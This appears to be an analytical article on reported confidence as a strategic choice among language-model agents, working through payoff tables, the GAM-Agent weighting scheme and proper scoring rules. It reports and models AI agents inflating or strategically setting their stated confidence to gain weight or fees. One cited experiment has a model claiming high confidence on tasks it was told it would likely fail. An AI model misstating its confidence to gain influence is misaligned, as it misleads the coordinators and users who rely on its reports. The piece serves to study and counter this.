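# Reported confidence as a strategic choice among language-model agents

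## Confidence reports and the game theory needed to study them

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt, and developers now often run several of them on the same task. Each running copy, with its own instructions, tools or documents, is an agent. A coordinator, which may be a few lines of code, another model or a person, combines the agents' answers into one. A common shortcut is to ask every agent how confident it is and give the most confident agents the most weight. An agent with no stake in the outcome has no reason to misstate its confidence, but if it gains from influence, the confidence it reports becomes a move in a game. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out what confidence such an agent would report.

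Suppose three agents give different answers to a hard question. Agent A believes its answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, agent B 0.3 and agent C 0.2, and these estimates are accurate. A coordinator follows the agent that reports the highest confidence. If the agents report what they believe, the coordinator follows A and is right half the time. Now suppose B earns a fee whenever the coordinator follows it. B still believes its chance is 0.3 but reports 0.6, so the coordinator switches to B's answer and its chance of being right drops to 0.3.

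An agent's belief, q, is the probability it privately assigns to its answer being correct. Its report, r, is the confidence it states to others. Inflation is reporting a confidence higher than one's belief, as Agent B does with q = 0.3 and r = 0.6. Some systems instead use reported uncertainty, U = 1 − r, so an agent that reports U = 0 claims certainty.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives the probability of the whole reply. This product tends to be lower for longer replies, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted confidence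 of 0.71. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as one minus this length-adjusted confidence, or 0.29 in this example. *GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, debate a question about a picture. Its formula instead averages two quantities over the tokens: the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates, and a term that grows as the gap between the two most likely tokens shrinks.

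For commercial models that hide their token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues count hedging words such as "might" and "possibly", weight each by its strength, adjust for the length of the reply, and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. With their published settings (a scale of 1.0 and an offset of 0.3), a reply with none of these words still gets an uncertainty of 0.43. Other researchers give the reply to a second model and ask it how sure the wording sounds; *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "I am not very sure" becoming 0.3. Wording is an imprecise measure of confidence. According to studies of human speakers and listeners cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

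The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In GAM-Agent, the prompt for the critic agents, which check the other agents' work, ends with a request to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Other methods are more demanding, such as asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree, or reading the model's internal activations.

These figures differ in how easily an agent can set them. A number in the reply is just text, so a model can write 95 as easily as 60. Hedging words are nearly as easy to control, since a model can simply leave out "might". Token probabilities are harder to steer because they come from the computation that produces the answer, though a different prompt or further training can change them. But as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), users and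 downstream agents see only the generated text. The signal that reaches other agents is therefore usually one the sender can choose.

Formal models sometimes treat reported confidence as a free choice when it isn't one. To prove that their game has an equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying an agent's strategy to a free choice of U between 0 and 1. But their running system computes U from token probabilities whenever they are available, and an agent does not choose those at will. The proof therefore fits a system in which agents state U directly better than it fits theirs.

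### Honest error and inflation

An agent may report 0.9 confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time for two reasons. It may hold q = 0.9 and overestimate its accuracy, which is honest miscalibration. Or it may correctly hold q = 0.7 but report 0.9 because the higher report benefits it. The coordinator's records look the same in both cases.

Language models often overstate their confidence by honest error, so an overconfident number should not be taken as evidence of strategy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts it made with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, although it had no rival forecasters to beat. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated figures for the same forecasts, so the model had information about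 its own reliability that its stated confidence did not accurately reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes even cruder reports from smaller instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The two errors need different corrections. If a model is reliably right 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, a coordinator can use a conversion table to correct its reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a fitted conversion of this kind reduced the calibration error of stated confidence in four models from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. The table may stop working against a strategic agent, which can report 0.99 once it learns that the coordinator reads 0.9 as 0.7.

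Telling the errors apart requires knowing q, but language models may not have beliefs of this sort at all. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that even if they do, stated confidence does not reliably indicate them. It adds that output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas beliefs are about propositions, and that it is unclear how to get from one to the other. Experimenters avoid the problem by setting q themselves. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell the model its true chance of success before it reports its confidence to a user who may hand it the task. The model earns a fee for getting the task, whether or not it succeeds. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, which ignorance of its own ability cannot explain.

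Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, instead freeze the confidence an agent gives before any incentive appears, treat it as q, and ask the same model to report again. Even a neutral second request produced figures that differed from the frozen ones by 0.185 on average. Because of this noise, the neutral reports are a more useful baseline than the frozen ones. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their reports rose 0.218 above that baseline. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the frozen figure is only a stand-in for belief, so the design gives stronger evidence that incentives change reports than of what the model believed.

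### When a report becomes strategic

A report is strategic when the agent's belief is private, the report affects the outcome, and the agent's payoff depends on that outcome. If any of these conditions fails, the agent has no incentive to misreport.

If the coordinator could observe q, it would use q and ignore r. Private information can also come from outside the model, such as from a document or database that only one agent can open. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) give each model a private signal along with the question. They warn that independent services competing for influence or rewards may exaggerate any confidence figure that determines their weight.

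A confidence report has no effect if it is only logged and never used. In working systems, however, confidence seems to matter even without a formal rule for using it. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) finds that more confident agents tend to have more influence on the others. More competent agents also gain influence, but influence was more closely linked to stubbornness than to competence.

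An agent's payoff is the number it is modelled as trying to maximise. For a company selling access to its model, this might be revenue. The model's own payoff is harder to specify and depends on training and prompts. An agent with a stake in the outcome does not always gain by inflating its reported confidence. If agent B's fee had depended only on the coordinator being right, B's expected fee would have been higher if the coordinator followed A, whose chance of being right was 0.5 compared with B's 0.3. A truthful report from B would have led the coordinator to follow A.

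### Equilibrium in a two-agent game

Two agents compete for one task, and the coordinator gives it to whichever reports the higher chance of success, tossing a coin if the reports are equal. Each agent believes its chance of success is 0.6. It can report this honestly (0.6) or inflate it (0.9). Getting the task is worth 10 points. An agent that inflates loses 2 points on average, because a later inspection sometimes catches the inflation. Each cell below lists agent 1's expected payoff first.

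| | Agent 2 reports honestly | Agent 2 inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 reports honestly** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Agent 1 inflates** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the choice that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. If agent 2 is honest, agent 1 gets 5 from honesty and 8 from inflation. If agent 2 inflates, agent 1 gets 0 from honesty and 3 from inflation. Inflation is therefore agent 1's best response whatever agent 2 does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for agent 2.

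A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing its choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is the bottom right cell, where both agents inflate their reported confidence and get 3 points each. Both would get 5 if they both reported honestly, but an agent that switches to honesty alone drops from 3 points to 0.

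Whether agents inflate their confidence depends on the penalty for doing so. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 adds 0.5 to an agent's probability of getting the task, which is worth 5 points, whatever the other agent does. If the penalty is 2 points, the agent still gains by inflating. If it is 6, honesty becomes the dominant strategy, and the equilibrium moves to the top left cell, where both agents report 0.6.

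So far, each agent has known how able the other is. In practice beliefs are private, so a strategy has to be a rule that assigns a report to each belief the agent might hold. For example, the payments could stay as in the table while each agent's chance of success is 0.9 or 0.6 with equal probability, and each agent sees only its own. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of rules in which each agent's rule maximises its expected payoff for every belief it might hold, given the others' rules and the probabilities of their private information.

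Honesty on both sides is not such an equilibrium. If its rival is honest, a weak agent (q = 0.6) that reports 0.6 to the coordinator can at best tie with another weak agent, for an expected 2.5 points. If it reports 0.9, it ties with a strong rival and beats a weak one, for an expected 7.5 points minus the 2 it loses by inflating, or 5.5. If the rival always reports 0.9, honesty earns the weak agent nothing and inflation earns it 3. A strong agent has no reason to report less than 0.9. In equilibrium, then, everyone reports 0.9 whatever they believe, and the reports carry no information. Honest reports would have sent the task to a strong agent whenever there was one, for a success rate of 82.5%, compared with 75% from a coin toss between identical reports.

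The coordinator in this example is a fixed rule, so it cannot learn to distrust the reports. Arghal and colleagues make the user a player who can stop believing them. They use the Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is stricter than the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It also requires that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible, that every choice be optimal when it is made, and that play depend on the past only through the agent's current reputation. In their two-period game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period.

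A coordinator can also change the payments. A truthful mechanism is a set of rules and payments under which reporting one's belief is a best response. Luo and colleagues aim for the stronger version, in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The fine of 6 points would make it dominant in the table, but the fine requires an inspector who can recognise inflation, and q is private. A coordinator can usually observe only the report and, eventually, whether the answer was right.

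### Calibration error and proper scores

One use of those two observations is to check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. The standard summary, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute gap between average confidence and the share correct, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

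ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 right, then states 0.5 on another 50 and gets 25 right. Its stated confidence is 0.2 too high in the first bin and matches its accuracy in the second, so averaging the gap over all 100 questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. Sarfati and colleagues examined a forecasting model whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a classifier reading the model's activations.

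It is not settled which source of confidence is best by this measure. Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that hedging language, scored by a separate model, was better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities. Earlier comparisons of stated and token confidence had conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

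ECE would make a poor basis for payment. The agent in the example got 60 of its 100 answers right, so it could have stated 0.6 every time and scored a perfect zero while telling the coordinator nothing about which answers to trust. Reports can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who states 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one.

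What a payment rule needs is a strictly proper score, a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest only when the report equals the belief. The best known is the Brier score. In the form that Zhou and colleagues use, an agent that reports r receives

S = 1 − (r − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer proves correct and 0 if it does not. An agent with belief q expects y = 1 with probability q, so its expected score is

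q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects the agent's own uncertainty, and no choice of report can change it. Only the last term depends on r. It is zero when r = q, and otherwise the agent loses exactly (r − q)² in expectation. For q = 0.6:

| Report r | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score | Loss against honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
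| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The squaring matters because, under the simpler rule 1 − |r − y|, the same agent maximizes its expected score by claiming certainty. It expects 0.60 from doing so and 0.52 from an honest report of 0.6.

The Brier score also works in the case where ECE failed. The agent with 35 correct answers in the first group and 25 in the second averages 0.75 with its reports of 0.9 and 0.5. It would average 0.76 by reporting 0.6 for every answer, and 0.77 by reporting the true rates of 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

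A proper score gives an agent an incentive to report its actual belief, even if that belief is wrong. An agent that holds q = 0.9 on questions it gets right 70% of the time will report 0.9, expect a score of 0.91 and receive 0.75 on average. Its report is honest, though the shortfall may give the agent or its developer a reason to improve the belief.

Small exaggerations reduce the score very little. At q = 0.6, a report of 0.65 loses 0.0025. This penalty is enough to discourage exaggeration when the score is the agent's only payoff, but if the extra 0.05 also gets the agent selected, the value of selection can easily exceed the loss.

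## Weighting agents by their reported uncertainty

GAM-Agent uses each agent's uncertainty to set its influence and does not reward accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the system at NeurIPS 2025, modelled it as a game with a payoff formula for each agent. They showed that the game has a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions but did not work out what it is. Solving their formulas shows that, over a wide range of settings, an agent does best by claiming certainty, whatever it believes.

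### How GAM-Agent reaches an answer

The system uses six agents, all running the same vision-language model with different prompts. Three are base agents: one lists the objects in the image, one describes the scene and one reads any text. The other three are critics, which join when a debate starts and check the facts, completeness and logic of what the base agents wrote.

Each base agent first answers the question on its own, and the system computes an uncertainty U for the answer. If the model's token probabilities are available, the system takes half the entropy at each token, adds half of one minus the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and averages the result over the reply. Suppose three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.80 and the gap is 0.5, so this token contributes 0.65. A token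 with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 0.07. U can exceed 1 because entropy over a large vocabulary can be well above 1, but the rest of the theory assumes that U lies between 0 and 1. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, such as GPT-4o, the system uses the number of hedging words instead.

The system then converts the uncertainties into weights that sum to 1:

w_i = exp(−βU_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(−βU_j)

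The constant β sets how sharply the weight falls as uncertainty rises. Zhang and colleagues use β = 1.5. If three agents have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their weights are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21. If the third agent, the least confident, could lower its figure to 0 while the others kept theirs, the weights would be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40, and it would have the most influence.

An integrator, which is another call to a model, receives the question, the three answers and their weights, and writes a single answer instead of taking a weighted vote. The sample integrator prompt in the appendix contains an instruction to resolve contradictions logically but nothing about weights, so it is hard to know how closely the final answer follows them.

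Next, to decide whether to hold a debate, the system computes the weighted average uncertainty, U_sys = Σ w_i U_i, and a conflict score that measures how much the agents' claims, evidence and logic disagree. For most of the models on image questions, a debate starts if U_sys is above 0.45 or the conflict score is above 0.55. The system then breaks the answers into separate claims, links each claim to a region of the image, and identifies those in dispute. The base agents argue about the disputed claims, the critics assess the arguments, and the system recomputes the uncertainties and weights before the integrator writes a new answer. The debate ends when U_sys drops below 0.15, when it changes by less than 0.01 between rounds, or after three rounds.

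An agent's reported uncertainty therefore controls both its influence and the length of the debate. In the example, U_sys is 0.27 with the original uncertainties, so a debate that began because the agents disagreed would continue. If the third agent reports an uncertainty of 0, U_sys falls to 0.11 and the debate stops.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues compared GAM-Agent with each base model working alone and with five other multi-agent systems. The closest rival was DebUnc, a debate system that also passes uncertainty figures between agents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning.

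| Base model | Alone | DebUnc | GAM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 82.61 | 87.65 | 89.02 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 88.39 | 91.12 | 91.82 |
| InternVL3-14B | 83.54 | 88.86 | 90.15 |
| GPT-4o | 83.13 | 86.15 | 87.04 |

The pattern was similar on other tests, and smaller models gained more. On MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects, the gains over the base model ranged from 2.7 points for Qwen2.5VL-72B to 5.2 for InternVL3-14B. On MVBench, a video test, they ranged from 3.7 to 6.6 points for the same two models. On V*Bench, which requires finding small details in an image, GPT-4o improved from 74.72% to 78.32%.

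To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using InternVL3-14B on MMBench.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88.80 |
| Weights fixed during the debate | 86.03 |
| No uncertainty measure | 85.47 |
| No debate | 84.52 |
| No claim parsing or evidence mapping | 84.08 |
| One agent | 83.66 |
| Base model alone | 83.45 |

The full GAM-Agent system scores 88.80% in this ablation and 90.15% in the main comparison, although both use the same model and test, three base agents and a limit of three rounds. In the appendix's cost comparison it scores 91.4%. DebUnc's 88.86% is below GAM-Agent's score in the main table but slightly above its score in the ablation. With Qwen2.5VL-7B, GAM-Agent falls further, from 89.02% in the main table to 86.53% in a separate study of debate length that also allowed three rounds. The gains over a single model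 are larger than these differences, but GAM-Agent's lead over its closest rival is not.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In the study of debate length, Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 82.97% with no debate rounds, when the system could only weight and merge the first answers. This was 0.4 points above the model alone. The first round of debate added 3.2 points, and allowing up to nine rounds added only about 0.4 more. With InternVL3-14B, the gain without debate was 1.1 points over the base model. So weighting the first answers seems to help little unless the agents then debate.

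The small effect of changing β also suggests that the exact weights matter little. An agent with U = 0 gets 1.6 times the weight of one with U = 1 at β = 0.5, and 20 times the weight at β = 3. Yet accuracy was 88.15% at β = 0.5, 88.80% at the default of 1.5, and 88.45% at β = 3. But fixing the weights during the debate lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with such a weak effect of β. One possible explanation is that the uncertainty measure helps more when used to decide when to debate than when used to decide whom to follow, though the fixed-weight version still had the measure.

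### The payoff assigned to each agent

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues define agent i's payoff as

u_i = w_i(1 − U_i) + λ Σ_{j≠i} w_j Sim(R_i, R_j) − γ Σ_k w_k U_k

The first term is the agent's weight times its confidence. The second term rewards the agent for agreeing with the others, with more credit for agreeing with heavily weighted ones. Sim(R_i, R_j) is the similarity in meaning between two replies, from 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for identical ones. The last term is a penalty applied to every agent when the group as a whole is uncertain, and its sum over all k agents is the U_sys that controls the debate. The positive constants λ and γ set the importance of agreement and of the shared penalty, but the published settings don't include their values.

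The game is non-zero-sum, so one agent's gain need not be another's loss. If two agents come to agree, both their payoffs can rise, and if the group becomes less uncertain, each agent's penalty shrinks.

If the answers of the three agents with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 have nothing in common, the agreement term is zero. With γ = 2, the third agent's payoff is then 0.21 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.27, or −0.46. If it gives the same answer but reports U = 0, its payoff rises to 0.40 − 2 × 0.11, or 0.18. It gains because it has more weight, its own term now counts as full confidence, and the group looks less uncertain.

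The paper also derives the weighting rule from this payoff, and it would be easy to read that derivation as a solution of the game. It takes the agents' answers and uncertainties as given and asks what weights would make the sum of all payoffs as large as possible. On its own, that problem would give all the weight to one agent, so Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for spreading the weight out. The result is an exponential rule in which each agent's score is

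λ × (its total similarity to the others) − (1 + Nγ)U_i

where N is the number of agents. The rule in the running system drops the agreement and penalty terms by setting λ = γ = 0, which leaves the simple exp(−βU_i). Both versions tell a coordinator how to respond to a set of uncertainties. Neither tells us which uncertainties the agents would report once they know the rule. The full version would in fact make low reports more valuable, since with N = 3 and γ = 2 it multiplies each agent's uncertainty by 7 before taking the exponential.

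### What the existence proof requires

A real agent chooses a whole reply, which makes the usual equilibrium theorems hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with Assumption 1.1, a simplification that fixes each agent's answer and lets the agent choose only the number U_i. Letting agents choose their answers as well would change the game. The paper also offers a second version in which a few continuous internal parameters determine both the reply and its uncertainty.

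The proof outline then relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any set of reports, each agent has one or more best responses. Together, these define a rule that maps each set of reports to the sets of reports that are best responses to it. A fixed point is a set of reports that is among the best responses to itself, so every agent is already playing a best response and the reports form a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the strategies and best responses meet certain conditions.

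The first conditions are that the set of strategies is non-empty, compact and convex. For numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its end points. If agents could report any uncertainty above 0 but not 0 itself, an agent that benefits from reporting less uncertainty would have no best choice, since it could always report a lower figure. Convex means that any point between two strategies is also a strategy. The interval from 0 to 1 meets all three conditions, but the set of written replies is not convex, because there is no reply halfway between "a red car" and "a brick building".

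The payoff must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in the reports never makes it jump. On a compact set, continuity ensures that every agent has a best response. It also gives the best responses a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of reports converges and the best responses to them converge too, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the reports. GAM-Agent's payoff is continuous in the reports when the answers are fixed, because the exponential weights change smoothly.

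The hardest condition is quasi-concavity. For any payoff level, the reports that give an agent at least that much must form a single unbroken interval. As the report increases, the payoff may rise, fall, or rise and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise. This guarantees that every report between two best responses is also a best response, which Kakutani's theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues call quasi-concavity a central challenge, but for the simplified game they say it can be met if the payoff is quasi-concave in U_i, which amounts to assuming the condition.

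They also mention mixed strategies, where an agent draws its report at random from a distribution. If the strategy set is compact and the payoff is continuous, a mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists, even without quasi-concavity. So the simplified game almost certainly has an equilibrium of some kind. But this doesn't establish what the agents report in equilibrium, since the existence theorem applies equally to games in which everyone is honest and games in which everyone claims certainty.

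### Solving the game

The results below are calculations from Zhang and colleagues' formulas and do not appear in their paper. These calculations use Assumption 1.1, under which each agent chooses U_i freely without changing its answer.

Start with fixed weights. Raising U_i by a small amount lowers the first term of the payoff at the rate w_i and increases the shared penalty at the rate γw_i. Nothing else changes, so the slope of the payoff is

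−(1 + γ)w_i

This slope is negative for any agent with nonzero weight, so reporting lower uncertainty always raises the agent's payoff, and U_i = 0 is a dominant strategy. With w_i = 1/3 and γ = 2, the slope is −1, so an agent that believes its answer has a 0.6 chance of being right gains 0.4 by reporting U = 0 instead of the honest 0.4.

In GAM-Agent the weights depend on the reports, which complicates the payoff. Suppose β = 1.5, λ = 0.5 and γ = 2, and three agents all give the same answer, so Sim = 1. If two of them report U = 0, the third agent's payoff varies with its own report as follows.

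| Its report U | Its weight | Confidence term | Agreement term | Penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.6667 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.096 | 0.404 | 0.191 | 0.3089 |
| 0.92 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.444 | 0.206 | 0.2475 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.201 | 0.2491 |

The payoff falls until U is about 0.92 and then rises slightly. By that point the agent's confidence term is almost zero. Raising U further shifts weight to the other two agents, with whom it agrees, and reduces the share of the group's uncertainty that comes from its own report.

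The rise is tiny, but it breaks quasi-concavity. An agent gets at least 0.249 by reporting U = 0.5 or U = 1, but not by reporting U = 0.92, so the reports that reach this level form two separate pieces. The proof's condition therefore fails for these values, and the theorem does not establish that this version of the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

Kakutani's conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, and this game still has one. If two agents report U = 0, the third's best response is also U = 0, by a wide margin, so all three claiming certainty is a Nash equilibrium.

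For λ up to 1, a stronger result holds. Let s be the average similarity between agent i's answer and the others' answers, and let V be the average uncertainty of the others, using their weights relative to one another in both averages. Agent i's report changes the other agents' weights by the same proportion, so it affects neither s nor V. The payoff can be rewritten as

u_i = λs − γV + w_i[1 − λs + γV − (1 + γ)U_i]

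When λ is at most 1, the expression in brackets is at least zero at U_i = 0, because s is also at most 1. Raising U_i lowers both the weight and the bracket, so their product is smaller at any U_i above 0 than at U_i = 0. Claiming certainty is therefore a dominant strategy for any number of agents, any positive β, any γ and any mixture of answers. The only equilibrium is for every agent to claim certainty, even if agents can randomise.

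All three agents then have a weight of 1/3, as they would if the system ignored uncertainty. U_sys is 0, so uncertainty never triggers a debate. If disagreement triggers one, the stopping rule ends it after the first round. Shortening debates might not reduce accuracy much, since most of the improvement in the study of debate length came from the first round. Skipping debates could reduce accuracy more, because removing debate altogether lowered InternVL3-14B's accuracy by 4.3 points.

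In the two-agent game with a cost for inflation, both agents would have been better off if both had been honest. Here the agents have nothing to regret. With identical answers, the sum of the three payoffs is

1 + 2λ − (1 + 3γ)U_sys

which is highest when everyone claims certainty. By this measure the group does as well as it possibly can when all three agents report U = 0. The person who asked the question may be worse off, but the user's interest in a correct answer does not enter the payoff.

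At larger values of λ, an agent can do better by claiming no confidence at all than by claiming certainty. With γ still at 2, identical answers and two agents at U = 0, the third agent gets 0.333 + 0.667λ by claiming certainty (U = 0) and 0.900λ − 0.201 by claiming no confidence (U = 1). The second is larger when λ is above about 2.29. Intermediate values of U do worse than at least one of these two reports, so the agent's best report jumps from U = 0 to U = 1 as λ passes that threshold.

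At λ = 2.5, for example, the jump raises its payoff from 2.00 to 2.05. The other two agents still do best at U = 0, although their payoffs drop from 2.00 to 1.62. It is then an equilibrium for one agent to report complete uncertainty and two to claim certainty, even though all three have given the same answer. This happens because the agreement term sums only over the other agents. An agent earns λ for weight held by others who agree with it but nothing for its own, so if λ is large enough, it gains by giving its weight away.

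This modest-looking agent's choice depends on λ, γ, β and the others' reports. An agent with a belief of 0.95 would make the same jump as one with a belief of 0.05, so the modest report is not a sign of greater honesty.

### Why beliefs drop out

None of the three terms in the payoff depends on whether the answer is right, so an agent's belief q does not matter to it. Three agents that give the same wrong answer with U = 0 each get 0.667 at λ = 0.5, the same as if they had all been right. Three agents that honestly report U = 0.4 and give unrelated answers each get 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even if one of them is correct.

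Zhang and colleagues describe the first term as a reward for high-quality responses, and treat low uncertainty as the sign of quality. This is reasonable for a well-calibrated agent that cannot control U, since its answers are more often correct when its uncertainty is low, but not for an agent that chooses U to increase its payoff.

Even without any strategic behaviour, low uncertainty can be misleading. In an example from the appendix, the system was asked which of two images was more colourful, a kitchen or an underwater scene with a stingray. It chose the underwater scene, which the researchers counted as wrong because that image had fewer different colours. The object agent's uncertainty was 0.099 and the scene agent's was 0.255. The text agent, which had found no text and advised leaving text analysis out, had the lowest uncertainty, at 0.083. Applying the weighting rule to these figures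 with β = 1.5 gives the object, scene and text agents weights of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36, with the text agent slightly ahead of the object agent before rounding. The text agent may well have been right that there was no text, but that was irrelevant to judging colour.

In another failure, the system wrongly answered that two rhinoceroses were the same colour. The researchers blamed the base agents for neglecting the effect of light and shadow. Only the scene agent had noted the soft sunlight, but its uncertainty was 0.948, which works out to a weight of 0.14. The critics let both errors through. The researchers concluded that confident agents can be wrong together, and that the system lacked an outside check to catch them.

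The agreement term in GAM-Agent's payoff makes this worse because it rewards agents for agreeing with each other whether or not they are right. In a later paper, *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?*, several of the same researchers argue that an aggregator can rely on consensus only if the agents' errors are independent (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Agents that share a bias in how they perceive images tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous ones, and the aggregator amplifies those mistakes. GAM-Agent's base agents are especially exposed to this problem because they are copies of one model with different prompts.

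A system needs outside information about correctness to stop agents from gaining influence by sounding sure. One way is to reward agents with a strictly proper score once the right answer is known, as Zhou and colleagues do. Another is to base the weights on past performance. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a debate system in which each agent looks up similar earlier debates and checks how often a given peer was right in them. If the reliability estimate is above 0.55, the system marks the peer's answer as high confidence. If the record is inconclusive, with an estimate between 0.45 and 0.55, it adds no mark. Sounding certain does not improve an agent's record. The method needs past questions with known answers, and it works less well on questions unlike them.

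### Measuring uncertainty instead of asking for it

GAM-Agent, however, measures U from its agents' output instead of letting them choose it. The published prompts for the base agents contain instructions to list objects, describe the scene or transcribe text, but nothing about weights or payoffs. No agent is told to maximise u_i, and nothing in the experiments suggests that any tried to.

The reply is largely right as a defence of the system as tested. The accuracy gains are real and came from models that were answering questions in the ordinary way, and the measured uncertainties seem to have carried some information. Zhang and colleagues compared the system's confidence with its accuracy and found a calibration error of 0.09 with the smallest InternVL3 model and 0.03 with the largest. The equilibrium calculation describes what would happen if agents, or the people who build them, began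 to adjust U to gain influence, so it does not predict that the tested agents will all end up at U = 0.

Even given this reply, the game-theoretic existence proof does not support the idea that GAM-Agent's own agents settle on honest reports. The proof applies to agents that choose U freely, and such agents claim certainty whenever λ is at most 1.

Some measures of uncertainty protect the system better than others. Hedging words are the easier measure to manipulate, but an agent gains little by dropping them under the published settings. If reply length is counted in words and each hedge has a strength of 1, a 100-word reply with five hedges gets an uncertainty of 0.438, and the same reply without them gets 0.426. If the other two agents stay at 0.438, dropping the hedges increases the agent's weight from 33.3% to 33.7%.

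A measure this flat is hard to exploit, but it also barely distinguishes a sure agent from an unsure one. For GPT-4o on image questions, uncertainty triggers a debate only if U_sys is above 0.50, which would take more than 30 hedges per 100 words on the same assumptions. GPT-4o still gained 3.9 points on MMBench, but probably mostly from the extra agents, the critics and the debates triggered by disagreement, and very little from the weights. Making the measure sensitive enough to distinguish sure agents from unsure ones would also increase the advantage of dropping hedges.

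The debate rounds may also let agents report confidence strategically. In these rounds, an agent's weight can either be based on U_i or rise with a confidence figure C_i in its package of arguments. If the agent writes that figure itself, it can choose it as freely as Assumption 1.1 supposes.

Token probabilities are harder to steer, but training can shift them unintentionally. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so although the model got better at maths, its token probabilities became a poorer guide to which answers to trust. Adding a small reward for low entropy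 worsened both the overconfidence and the miscalibration, while a small reward for high entropy reduced them.

Rising confidence can accompany better performance. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning, but training on high-reward examples produced much lower entropy than training on low-reward ones, which suggests the model became surer mainly where it did well. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models only to lower their entropy, without information about right answers, improved their scores on five maths and science tests across several model families. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored close to zero because they struggled to follow the instructions. Accuracy and confidence rose together during training, so a developer who trained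 an agent this way might improve its answers and also increase its influence.

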